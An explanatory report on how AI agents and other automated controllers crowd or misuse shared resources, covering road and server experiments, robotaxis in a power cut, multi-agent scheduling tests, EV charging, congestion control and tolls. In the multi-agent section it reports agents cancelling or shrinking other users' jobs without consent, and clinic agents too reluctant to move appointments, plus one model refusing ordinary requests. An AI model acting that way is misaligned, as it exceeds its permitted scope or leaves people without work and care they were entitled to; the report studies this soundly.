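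After the warning, some people usually took the advertised road and others usually avoided it, and these habits lasted through the game. On average, people took it 51 percent of the time. Of 100 agents in the same situation, 98 took it on fewer than 10 percent of days. The stable differences between people are a plausible reason for their nearly even split, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The human and agent tests also took place at different times and with different incentives.

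Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, in 24 groups that all received the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Agents' average trip, minutes | People's average trip, minutes | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |

People could balance the roads when there were five agents, but when there were 15, all the agents took the same road on 80 percent of days, and the five people could do little except take the other one. If 15 drivers use one road and five use the other, trips take 80 and 40 minutes, close to the measured averages. In the groups with 15 agents, people took the advertised road 91 percent of the time and had much shorter trips than they would have had with an even split.

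Participants seem to have learned this from their travel times rather than by working out who the other players were. They knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many. Afterwards, they estimated that AI agents made up 63 to 69 percent of their group, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75 percent.

This is the opposite of what happened in the simulated town of Csömör, where selfish learning vehicles gained a little and left human drivers worse off. Here the agents do worse, and so does anyone who lets one choose a route. This doesn't show in the group average, which with ten agents was almost the same as for people alone, even though the agents' trips were nine minutes longer than the people's.

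### Good news about a server

Correct information can have an effect similar to that of the traffic warning, whose forecast turned out to be false. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, November 2026), 16 agents each had one computing job and could send it to either of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B could complete two. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which jobs it completed, and the other agents had to try again before a deadline.

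In a preliminary test, both servers, A and B, stayed running, and every agent saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. With GPT-6 Luna, all 16 agents first chose A, which completed six jobs. The ten rejected agents saw that B had been idle and all moved there, where two succeeded. The remaining eight all went back to A. This happened in each of 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

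In the main tests, server A failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. When Luna agents could also see the request counts, explaining to them that A might recover and would then stay up cut the share of missed deadlines from 61 to 7 percent, because the agents became willing to try a server despite an outdated bad report.

To see how agents respond to a discovery, the researchers fixed the earlier rounds by program. Nine jobs remained, there was one round left, and one agent had just completed a job at A. In some runs the other agents received a record of this success, and in others they didn't. The number of jobs completed in the last round is

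min(requests to A, 6) + min(requests to B, 2)

so seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. With Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, all nine agents chose A in every run in which they knew about the possible recovery and saw the record. A completed six jobs and B stood idle.

Again, this isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that moved to B alone would have been certain to finish, while each agent at A had a six-in-nine chance. Telling the Haiku agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing. The agents received the same prompt and couldn't see one another's choices, so they weren't following a leader. If each had chosen A with a probability of 74 percent, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average, the most that independent agents with the same odds can achieve.

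Sharing the record still did more good than harm in this test. Haiku agents completed about 4.25 jobs in the last round without it and six with it, so the result with the record was inefficient but not a degradation. When the researchers reduced A's capacity to three jobs, however, sharing the record lowered Luna's completions from 4.7 to 3.75. Crowding caused no loss when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second round to finish.

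In a comparison of five models, all of them left server capacity unused. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their valid requests to server A and completed six jobs or slightly more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent about two thirds of its requests to the smaller one, and completed 4.9 jobs. Sol and Opus reasoned before answering, so reasoning by each agent didn't solve the problem.

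The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one.

| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for all nine agents | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
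| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Both versions used the same numbers equally often and differed only in the grouping. Sol sent about 73 percent of its requests to A in both. When each group shared a number, most Sol groups sent every request to A and several sent most of theirs to B, so each group tended to crowd one server. With different numbers, the choices varied within each group. This comparison is the clearest evidence that shared input caused the loss, because neither the content of the prompts nor the overall popularity of the servers can explain it.

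In a related test, Sol agents never chose B when their number was below 0.7 and usually chose it when the number was higher, although nobody had suggested such a rule. Luna and Haiku mostly ignored their numbers. Opus, which the researchers tested only with different numbers, refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

Explicit instructions also had mixed results. When the researchers told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and let the rest choose freely, Haiku's average rose to 7.33 jobs, but Luna's fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the other agents also moved to B. When the instructions assigned every agent to a server, Sol and Haiku followed them exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents with low draws varied by chance.

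### Does more capacity reverse the effect?

Similar agents can waste capacity by crowding together. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that whether a mix of different models that learn from experience does better depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. An overload occurred whenever requests exceeded this capacity.

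Each agent ran on a very small language model (124 to 410 million parameters) from the GPT-2, Pythia or OPT family. The model read a list of recent request totals and gave probabilities for the next total. A program added up the probabilities of totals within capacity to estimate the chance of there being room. Each agent also had a disposition between 0 and 1. At 1 it requested access with the estimated probability, at 0 it did the reverse, and in between it mixed the two. In the more sophisticated versions, agents adjusted their dispositions based on their results, and in one version they also formed groups with similar agents.

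When capacity was below about half the population, the simplest version had the fewest overloads. At higher capacities, the versions with different models and learning had almost none. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, but with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn.

The simplest version had an advantage that cheap software would not normally have, because its designer had to know both the capacity and the number of agents. Johnson withheld these numbers from the other agents. Johnson's list of versions describes the simplest one as identical language models, but according to the methods section, each agent requests access at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Expected demand therefore equals capacity.

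The versions that combined different models with learning also had a built-in tendency, because their agents' starting dispositions were evenly spaced from 0 to 1. For every agent that followed its forecast, another did the opposite. If their forecasts agree, about half the agents request access whatever the capacity is. Agents that flipped fair coins would have the same average demand, and a calculation for seven agents compares fair coins with Johnson's weighted coins.

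| Capacity | Overload with weighted coins | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The reversal appears even without language models, between capacities of three and four, about half the population. At a capacity of one, Johnson's group-forming agents overloaded the resource 91.5 percent of the time, close to the 94 percent for fair coin flips. Learning and group formation changed the results somewhat, and forming groups reduced overloads when the resource was scarce. But the position of the reversal may reflect average demand more than intelligence.

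Overload is also an incomplete measure of success. At a capacity of six, agents that decide by flipping fair coins almost never overload the resource, but on average they leave 2.5 of the six places empty. Johnson notes that some agents "won" 84 percent of rounds at a capacity of one, when the system was nearly always overloaded. Agents earned a point for staying away during an overload, so most of those wins came from not using the resource.

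GPT-2 dates from 2019, and all seven agents ran on models far weaker than those in the road and server experiments. Johnson argues that small devices will run such models without an internet connection, and cites a test of larger models as support. In that test, reported in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents shared a resource with room for two. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31 percent.

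Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in more than model size, including in the personalities the prompts gave the agents. In groups of three with room for one, agents described as cautious overloaded the resource in 25 percent of rounds, while agents described as optimistic did so in 89 percent. The comparison with coin flips is stronger evidence than the comparison between model sizes, and it agrees with the two-road game, where coin flips also beat the agents.

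### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city. Many traffic signals went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

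According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator in a filing that the car then waits for an answer, which usually comes quickly.

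This procedure worked for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers took longer, so some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. Waymo had been sending some cars back to their depots since about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the rest.

The stops coincided because all the cars followed the same cautious rule and relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut put them in the same unusual situation within a few hours. If the staff could answer ten requests a minute and five arrived, almost no car would wait. If 12 arrived, the backlog would grow by two a minute, so after half an hour 60 cars would be waiting and a new request would wait six minutes for an answer. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote workers it had per car, so the real figures are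 unknown.

The wait also imposed an externality on the other cars in the queue for an answer and on the traffic behind a stationary car, which the rule for requesting help didn't factor in. A request briefly delays one car and may prevent a crash, so it is worthwhile when requests are rare. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks and warns of the danger when robotaxis lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention a loss of connection.

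According to Waymo's filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers, so not all the stops happened at dark signals. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county's transport authority (SFCTA) of a public hearing in March 2026, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure is probably the number of stops, since no more than 829 cars were there.

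The same summary reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At the hearing, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

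Waymo accepts that its cars added to the congestion but says the dark traffic signals were the main cause. Nobody has estimated how well traffic would have moved if human drivers had replaced the robotaxis, so it is unknown how much the robotaxis worsened it. The delays to emergency crews are better documented than the effect on ordinary trips.

In the server experiment, spreading requests out recovered the lost capacity because one server was idle while agents crowded the other. The robotaxis had no second team of remote workers, so giving each car different random numbers would not have solved their problem. The backlog could shrink only if the cars asked fewer questions or got faster answers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation.

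Shared software made this repair easier because one update could change how every car behaves at a dark signal. But the update applies to a situation that Waymo has already seen. In November 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

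## Separate agents for separate users on shared infrastructure

The agents in the road and server games made one simple choice at a time and couldn't talk to each other. Agents in everyday use can read files, send messages, and start or cancel jobs, and each may know only what its own user wants. Paliskara and Namchittai built 77 scenarios to test how well such agents share a resource. The scenarios cover four settings: researchers who share an overnight computing budget, programmers who want their changes in the next release, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups who place one food order or make one booking.

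The researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents in some teams could message one another, but those in silent teams could not. The researchers ran most scenarios 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

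### Too many jobs for one budget

In one computing scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs waiting to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the units AI companies use to measure text, but the budget is 100 million.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the jobs are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 72 million | Evidence for an executive review on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 | 54 million | The final version of a paper |
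| Omar | 40 | 72 million | Routine checks |
| Rosa | 2, in sequence | 90 million | A feature that can wait until Friday |

A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, using 99 million tokens. Each additional job of Viktor's adds less to the score, so five of them score 82 percent of what all ten would. But Viktor has asked for all ten, and an agent that works only for him has little reason to stop at five. Splitting the tokens evenly would do worse than the sensible plan, because 25 million tokens are probably too few to finish even the first of Rosa's two jobs.

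Across the computing scenarios, teams running on Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value with messages and 7 percent without them, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. With Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12 percent with messages and 2 percent without them, while the coordinator achieved 32 percent. The coordinators also fell well short of the best possible value, so dividing the work among agents was not the only difficulty.

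One cause was that many agents did nothing. In teams of four running on Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents acted at least once, but in teams of 16 only 10 percent did. The larger teams averaged fewer active agents in total, about 1.6 compared with 2.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. Inaction didn't save tokens, because the jobs started automatically and used up the budget until an agent stopped them. Low scores in larger teams were most closely linked to tokens spent on jobs that never finished. But the large and small teams worked on different scenarios, so some of the decline may be due to harder tasks.

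Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. This hurt the users whose jobs were affected, but the group usually scored higher in runs where it happened than in other runs of the same scenario. When the budget covers only a third of the work, agents have to cancel some jobs. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

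The release scenarios show most clearly that teams failed to rank tasks by value. Four agents each had to repair a proposed code change and merge it before a deadline. Each change had to pass automated checks before it could merge, and the agents shared one or two machines to run them. In one scenario, the checks needed 130 minutes and only 105 remained, so one change had to miss the release. With Opus 5, teams delivered 81 percent of the best achievable value, while the coordinator delivered 92 percent.

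In that scenario, the team agents and the coordinator all received a note asking them to put the most valuable changes first and let the least critical one slip. Across the release scenarios, when a team merged two changes, the more valuable one went first only 19 to 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random order and 97 to 100 percent for the coordinator. Each team agent knew why its own user's change mattered but had to judge the others from their comments. The teams needed a shared ranking more than they needed a coordinator. When the researchers told Opus 5 agents the order of priority, teams reached about 97 percent of the best value with nobody in charge.

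### When talking doesn't help

The clinic scenarios had between 17 and 52 agents, one for each caller. The calendar was full, so to book an urgent patient in time, an agent had to move another patient's routine appointment, find that patient a new slot and notify them. Some urgent patients gave all the important facts in one call, while for others the facts arrived over two to five calls. The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one.

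| Model | One call, coordinator | One call, team | Several calls, coordinator | Several calls, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 71% | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 85% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92% | 83% | 76% | 68% |

The gap was small for three of the models when one agent heard everything, and it grew when the facts were scattered. Direct messages did little to close it. Silent teams did as well as or better than talking teams with every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81 percent of the time and talking teams 70 percent. All the agents could read and write shared patient notes, so silent teams could still pass on information.

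In 80 percent of the Opus 5 teams' failures with scattered facts, some agent knew everything relevant by the end, but the team didn't act on it. The agents usually booked the urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Unlike selfish drivers, these agents seem to have harmed the group by being too reluctant to inconvenience anyone.

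Better instructions prevented most of these failures. The researchers told every team agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent with Opus 5, above the coordinator's 84.3, and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent with Sonnet 5, above the coordinator's 74.2. These results show that separate agents can do this job well, and that much of the original gap came from how the agents understood their task. They don't show that teams are better than a coordinator, because the coordinator did not get the new instructions.

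The group orders failed for a different reason. One user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In teams, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it paid before the message reached its working context. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent. Giving one lead agent the sole right to pay did no better than a rerun, so the main problem was late information, not the number of agents that could pay.

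Programming tests gave results similar to those of the budget scenarios. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents assigned one feature each did worse than one agent assigned both. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Some decline would be expected if a group succeeds only when every agent does. But if each agent had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs, groups of three would have succeeded 57 percent of the time and groups of four 47 percent.

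### Cars that wait for cheap electricity

Other software besides language models also acts for one user on a shared system. Many electric cars, for example, can schedule their own charging, with the local objective of keeping the owner's bill low. They wait for the cheapest hours, which helps the power system because electricity is cheap when demand is low or the wind is strong. But the electrical transformer that supplies a few homes can support only a few cars charging at once. If all the cars wait for the same hour, their combined demand can exceed the old peak.

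In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) measured this in a randomized experiment with 202 cars in Alberta, Canada. Some owners earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Others earned the same amount at any hour but let an app schedule their charging so that cars took turns. A control group received no incentive. Few electric car owners in the area were neighbours, so the researchers assigned the cars to groups of ten and calculated the load as if each group shared a transformer.

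| Effect on the transformers | Reward for cheap hours | Charging scheduled by the app |
|---|---|---|
| Overload outside the cheap hours | −70% | −66% |
| Overload during the cheap hours | +133% | −20% (could be chance) |
| Highest load, compared with the control group | +24% | −17% |

The reward raised the total overload across all hours by only about 10 percent, which is probably within the margin of error. The increase in the highest load matters more, because the highest load determines how large a transformer the street needs. By that measure, the reward degraded the network compared with the flat price the control group paid. Owners rarely overrode the app, but 20 of the 70 cars it scheduled left the experiment, compared with nine of the 70 in the reward group. Nine of the 20 left because of software trouble with Tesla accounts.

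The Alberta reward stayed at 3.5 cents however many cars responded. Market prices rise with demand, and Hirth (2026) argues in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* that most research has overlooked this. Of the 38 simulation studies Hirth reviewed, 34 kept prices fixed, and almost all the studies found a new peak. Five of six studies based on real charging data, including the one in Alberta, also found one.

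Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had an electric car that charged when electricity was cheapest. Before the cars were added, the group's highest load was 143 kilowatts. Fifty cars charging at once, at 11 kilowatts each, can draw 550 kilowatts. With prices fixed at their 2025 levels, the peak rose by 260 percent, even after adjusting for the extra electricity the cars used. Hirth then assumed that similar households across Germany had the same cars and that their charging affected the wholesale price. As more cars charged in the cheapest hour, its price rose until other hours cost the same. Charging then spread out, and the adjusted peak rose by only 5 percent.

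This resembles a user equilibrium, with price in place of travel time. But the price reflects national supply and demand, so it protects a local transformer only if the cars are spread evenly. When only a quarter of neighbourhoods had the cars, the peak there rose by about three quarters. Early owners tend to live near each other. The model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that retailers don't yet do this.

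Prices can also make matters worse if devices respond to them late. Belgium's grid operator publishes a price every minute to encourage companies to correct power shortages and surpluses, but the price reaches them about two minutes late. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi et al., 2026) simulates batteries that charge or discharge at full power whenever this price crosses a threshold. If the grid is short of 100 megawatts and 300 megawatts of batteries respond, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 megawatts, and the operator has to pay other plants to remove it.

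Adding 200 megawatts of batteries cut the operator's balancing costs by about 12.5 percent, but at 450 megawatts or more, the costs were higher than with no added batteries. The owners still made money, so they had no financial reason to stop. Companies settle their accounts on 15-minute averages, in which the minute-by-minute swings mostly cancel out, so the price they pay or receive doesn't reflect much of the trouble they cause.

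The German and Belgian cases differ mainly in the information the devices have. Hirth's cars plan around prices that already include the whole fleet's response. The Belgian batteries all react to an old price, each as if the others would not.

### Two algorithms on one internet link

When a computer sends a large file over the internet, a congestion-control algorithm sets the sending speed. Many senders may share a link on the way, and they can't signal one another to slow down. The algorithm detects congestion only from delays and lost packets of data, and adjusts the speed accordingly.

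The two main algorithms respond to different signals. CUBIC sends more and more data until the queue at the link overflows and a packet is lost, then cuts the amount of data it has in transit by 30 percent. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, estimates how much data the link can carry per second and how long a round trip takes when there is no queue. It keeps at most twice the product of these estimates in transit. On a link that carries 100 megabits per second with a 40-millisecond round trip, the product is half a megabyte, so a BBR sender alone on the link keeps at most one megabyte in transit. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 40 percent of internet traffic uses BBR.

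*A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) explains why BBR and CUBIC can disturb each other. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can drain and it can measure the round-trip time without queuing. CUBIC doesn't stop, so some of the queue may remain. In one experiment, this made BBR's estimate 34 percent too high. BBR therefore kept more data in transit and crowded out CUBIC. By the next check, CUBIC was sending so little that the queue drained. BBR corrected its estimate and slowed down, and CUBIC recovered until the cycle began again.

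BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders use it. Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) found in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* that a few BBR senders among many CUBIC senders get much more than an equal share of the link, but that each additional BBR sender adds little to the group's total. Suppose, to simplify, that the BBR senders together always take 40 percent of a 100-megabit link with ten senders.

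| BBR senders | Speed of each BBR sender, megabits per second | Speed of each CUBIC sender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |

With four BBR senders, nobody gains by switching. A CUBIC sender that switched to BBR would drop from 10 to 8 megabits per second, and a BBR sender that switched back would drop to 8.6. Mishra and colleagues found such stable mixtures in experiments, with more CUBIC senders where the link could hold a longer queue. They also found that queueing delay hardly changed until every sender used BBR. A shorter queue would benefit everyone, but the remaining CUBIC senders have no reason to switch if they optimize mainly for speed. Road capacity can behave similarly, if automated cars can keep short gaps only behind other automated cars.

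Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers, objected in a mailing-list thread of the same title (Taht, 2022) that the analysis covers long, steady transfers, not short ones such as web pages. Google has also changed BBR since. On a test network, Sarpkaya and colleagues found that the original version took more than its share from a CUBIC sender when the link could hold only a short queue, while the second version took less than its share with queues of any length. Existing models did not fit the third version, from 2023.

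Tests of that third version over Wi-Fi suggest that the swings persist. In *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025), BBR and CUBIC alternated, one rising toward 7.5 megabits per second while the other fell to 2 or 3. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (2025) found that BBR consistently dominated CUBIC when the router served packets in order of arrival, and that other ways of managing the queue changed the result. Fairness between the algorithms therefore depends partly on the router, which neither sender controls.

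### How these systems compare with roads

| | Roads | Home charging | Internet links | Agents with separate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a controller sees the effect of its choice | Seconds at a signal, up to a day for a route | Minutes to a day for prices; owners may never see an overload | Usually a fraction of a second | The agent's next turn, sometimes after it has committed |
| Direct communication | Rare | Rare, unless one app schedules the cars | None between competing senders | Messages and shared notes |
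| Effect of too much demand | Blocked junctions, lower flow | Faster wear on transformers | Longer queues, lost packets, unequal shares | Tokens wasted on unfinished jobs |
| Control over the whole system | A city sets the signals but not the routes | A utility owns the transformer but not the cars | No single owner | Often one lab, company or clinic |

Fast feedback doesn't always prevent oscillation. Congestion signals cross the internet in milliseconds, yet BBR and CUBIC can oscillate for minutes because BBR may keep a wrong estimate for ten seconds. The Belgian batteries act on information that is two minutes old, and they overshoot because they respond at full power. A controller can remain stable despite a long delay if it makes small changes, as when only a few drivers switch roads each day.

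AI agents can communicate far more easily than drivers or internet senders, and communication raised the value that Opus 5 agents got from a shared computing budget from 7 to 30 percent of the maximum. But the clinic teams that did not talk to each other did well with shared notes, while the agents placing group orders failed even though they had been sent the right message. Agents need the relevant information before they decide, whether through direct conversation or another route such as shared notes, and they have to act on it.

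All these systems work well enough with plenty of spare capacity, but they lose different things without it. A crowded internet link still carries data at close to its full rate, so competition mostly changes who gets the capacity and how long packets wait. A road, however, can carry fewer cars once queues block its junctions. The computing budget is more like the road, since tokens spent on an unfinished job produce nothing. Adding agents to an overcommitted budget could therefore reduce the total work done, not just divide it differently.

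A lab that owns its budget can replace separate agents with a coordinator, but no city could assign a route to every driver, and nobody can set the speed of every internet sender. The internet has still avoided a general congestion collapse for many years. Mishra and colleagues think this is likely because the vast majority of senders used similar, well-understood algorithms. Agents that work for different people don't have comparable common rules yet, and Paliskara and Namchittai call for a standard protocol.

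## Ways to make local decisions serve the network

A city can change what a route costs, even though it can't assign a route to every driver. A company can change the goals of its learning programs. Other remedies limit how much traffic enters a district, direct part of the traffic, or spread similar agents out. Each requires information that may be hard to get, and most require somebody to accept a worse result than they would get by choosing selfishly.

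### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay their trip causes others, which is the number of users times the extra delay each one experiences.

In the two-road example, the short road takes 60 minutes times its share of drivers, so the toll should also be worth 60 minutes times that share. When drivers split evenly, the short road takes 30 minutes and its toll is worth another 30, which together match the hour on the wide road. If more drivers took the short road, its driving time and toll would add up to more than an hour, so they would switch back. The average driving time falls from 60 minutes to 45.

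To set this toll, the city has to know how delay rises with traffic and how much drivers would pay to save half an hour. A toll that is somewhat too low or too high would still help. A toll worth only 10 minutes would leave five sixths of drivers on the short road, and one worth 50 minutes would leave one sixth. In either case, the average trip would take about 52 minutes, achieving more than half of the possible time savings.

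At the ideal toll, however, no driver is better off before the city uses the revenue. Half of them still drive for an hour, and the other half pay a toll worth as much as the time they save. The whole gain, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver, is in the toll revenue. Every driver gains if the city returns this money equally, but none do if the city wastes it.

Drivers also differ in what they can pay. Suppose half would pay up to $20 to save 30 minutes and the other half only $5. With a $10 toll, the first group takes the toll road and the second takes the free one. The first group gets a saving worth $20 for $10, while the second still drives for an hour and gains only if it receives some of the revenue. In a real city, a toll leaves some people with little money worse off because they have no slower free road to take instead.

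Whether tolls burden the poor more than the rich depends on the city. *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) cites conflicting studies and concludes that theory can't settle the question. *Fuel tax loss in a world of electric mobility* (2024) simulated a toll for a metropolitan region. The toll raised €784 million a year but left the average traveller worse off by 11 cents a day, a total loss of about €191 million a year. The region could in principle compensate everyone and have €593 million left.

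A city can instead give each person driving credits and let them trade. People who drive little can then sell credits to those who drive a lot. In the simulations of *Market Design for Tradable Mobility Credits* (2021), a toll increased inequality when the city kept the revenue. But even when everyone receives the same number of credits, some travellers can end up worse off because they need more credits than they received and have to buy the rest.

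### What New York's toll has achieved

New York began charging most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in January 2025, with lower prices at night. The charge is a crude marginal-cost toll because it doesn't change with traffic from minute to minute, and a car that drives around all day pays the same as one that parks. Taxis and ride-hailing cars pay $0.75 or $1.50 per passenger trip, so they pay nothing for driving empty.

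A toll on only some roads could also push traffic onto the others. Before New York introduced its congestion toll, 90 percent of economists in one survey expected much less congestion inside the zone, but most were unsure about the roads just outside. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), which cites the survey, uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large American cities. Speeds in the zone were 11 percent higher than this comparison predicted, and roads outside it got faster too. On outside roads where at least 80 percent of drivers also crossed the zone, speeds rose by 6.4 percent. Trips that stayed outside the zone, whose drivers paid no toll, became 0.4 to 1.9 percent faster.

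These small gains matter because such trips vastly outnumber those into the zone and, according to Cook and colleagues, account for most of the benefit to drivers. Several of the researchers work for Google, which supplied the traffic data.

Results on other measures vary more. The MTA, the state agency that runs the toll, estimated that there were 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year. Trains' *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success* reports the agency's speed figures and a projection of more than $550 million in net revenue for 2025. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of public data, covers the toll into September 2026.

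| Measure | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering in the first year (MTA) | −11% | An estimate based on earlier years |
| Weekday entries, March to mid-September 2026 (SparkyData) | −3.4% | The same months of 2025 |
| Weekday speed in the zone, 2025 (Trains) | +4% | Before the toll |
| Speed in the zone (Cook and colleagues) | +11% | An estimate of speed without the toll |
| Yellow-taxi speed (SparkyData) | 6.5 mph, the lowest on record | Earlier years |

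The last two rows can both be right. Taxis could be slower than ever even if the toll helps, as long as traffic would have slowed further without it. The measures also cover different vehicles and hours. In 2026, SparkyData found 7 percent fewer cars, pickups and vans entering on weekdays but 2 percent more taxis and ride-hailing cars. Taxis and ride-hailing cars pay by the trip and make up more than a third of the total.

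Faster traffic had some effects that average travel times don't capture. *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or about 5 to 6 percent. *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (Spangler, 2026) reports that a city study found almost no statistically significant change in pollution, although many had hoped for cleaner air. Cook and colleagues found no detectable change in fine particles either.

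The early evidence on fairness is mildly reassuring. Cook and colleagues found that rich and poor neighbourhoods shared the speed gains broadly. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) found larger reductions in trips from higher-income neighbourhoods, though its comparison is descriptive. Neither result shows what happened to low-paid workers who have to drive into the zone.

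### Rewards that count the effect on others

A toll works on anyone who cares about money. The designer of a learning program can put the same cost directly into its reward, so that nobody has to pay. The difference reward is

reward for agent i = system score − system score without agent i

Suppose 100 cars use the two roads, 75 of them on the short one, and the score is minus the total travel time. Each of the 75 cars takes 45 minutes. If one of them were removed, the other 74 would take 44.4 minutes each and the total would fall by 89.4 minutes, made up of 45 minutes for the removed car's own trip and 44.4 minutes of delay to the others. A car on the wide road adds only 60 minutes to the total. A car on the short road therefore gets a reward of −89.4 and would get about −60 on the wide road, so it learns to switch. Cars stop switching when 50 are left on the short road.

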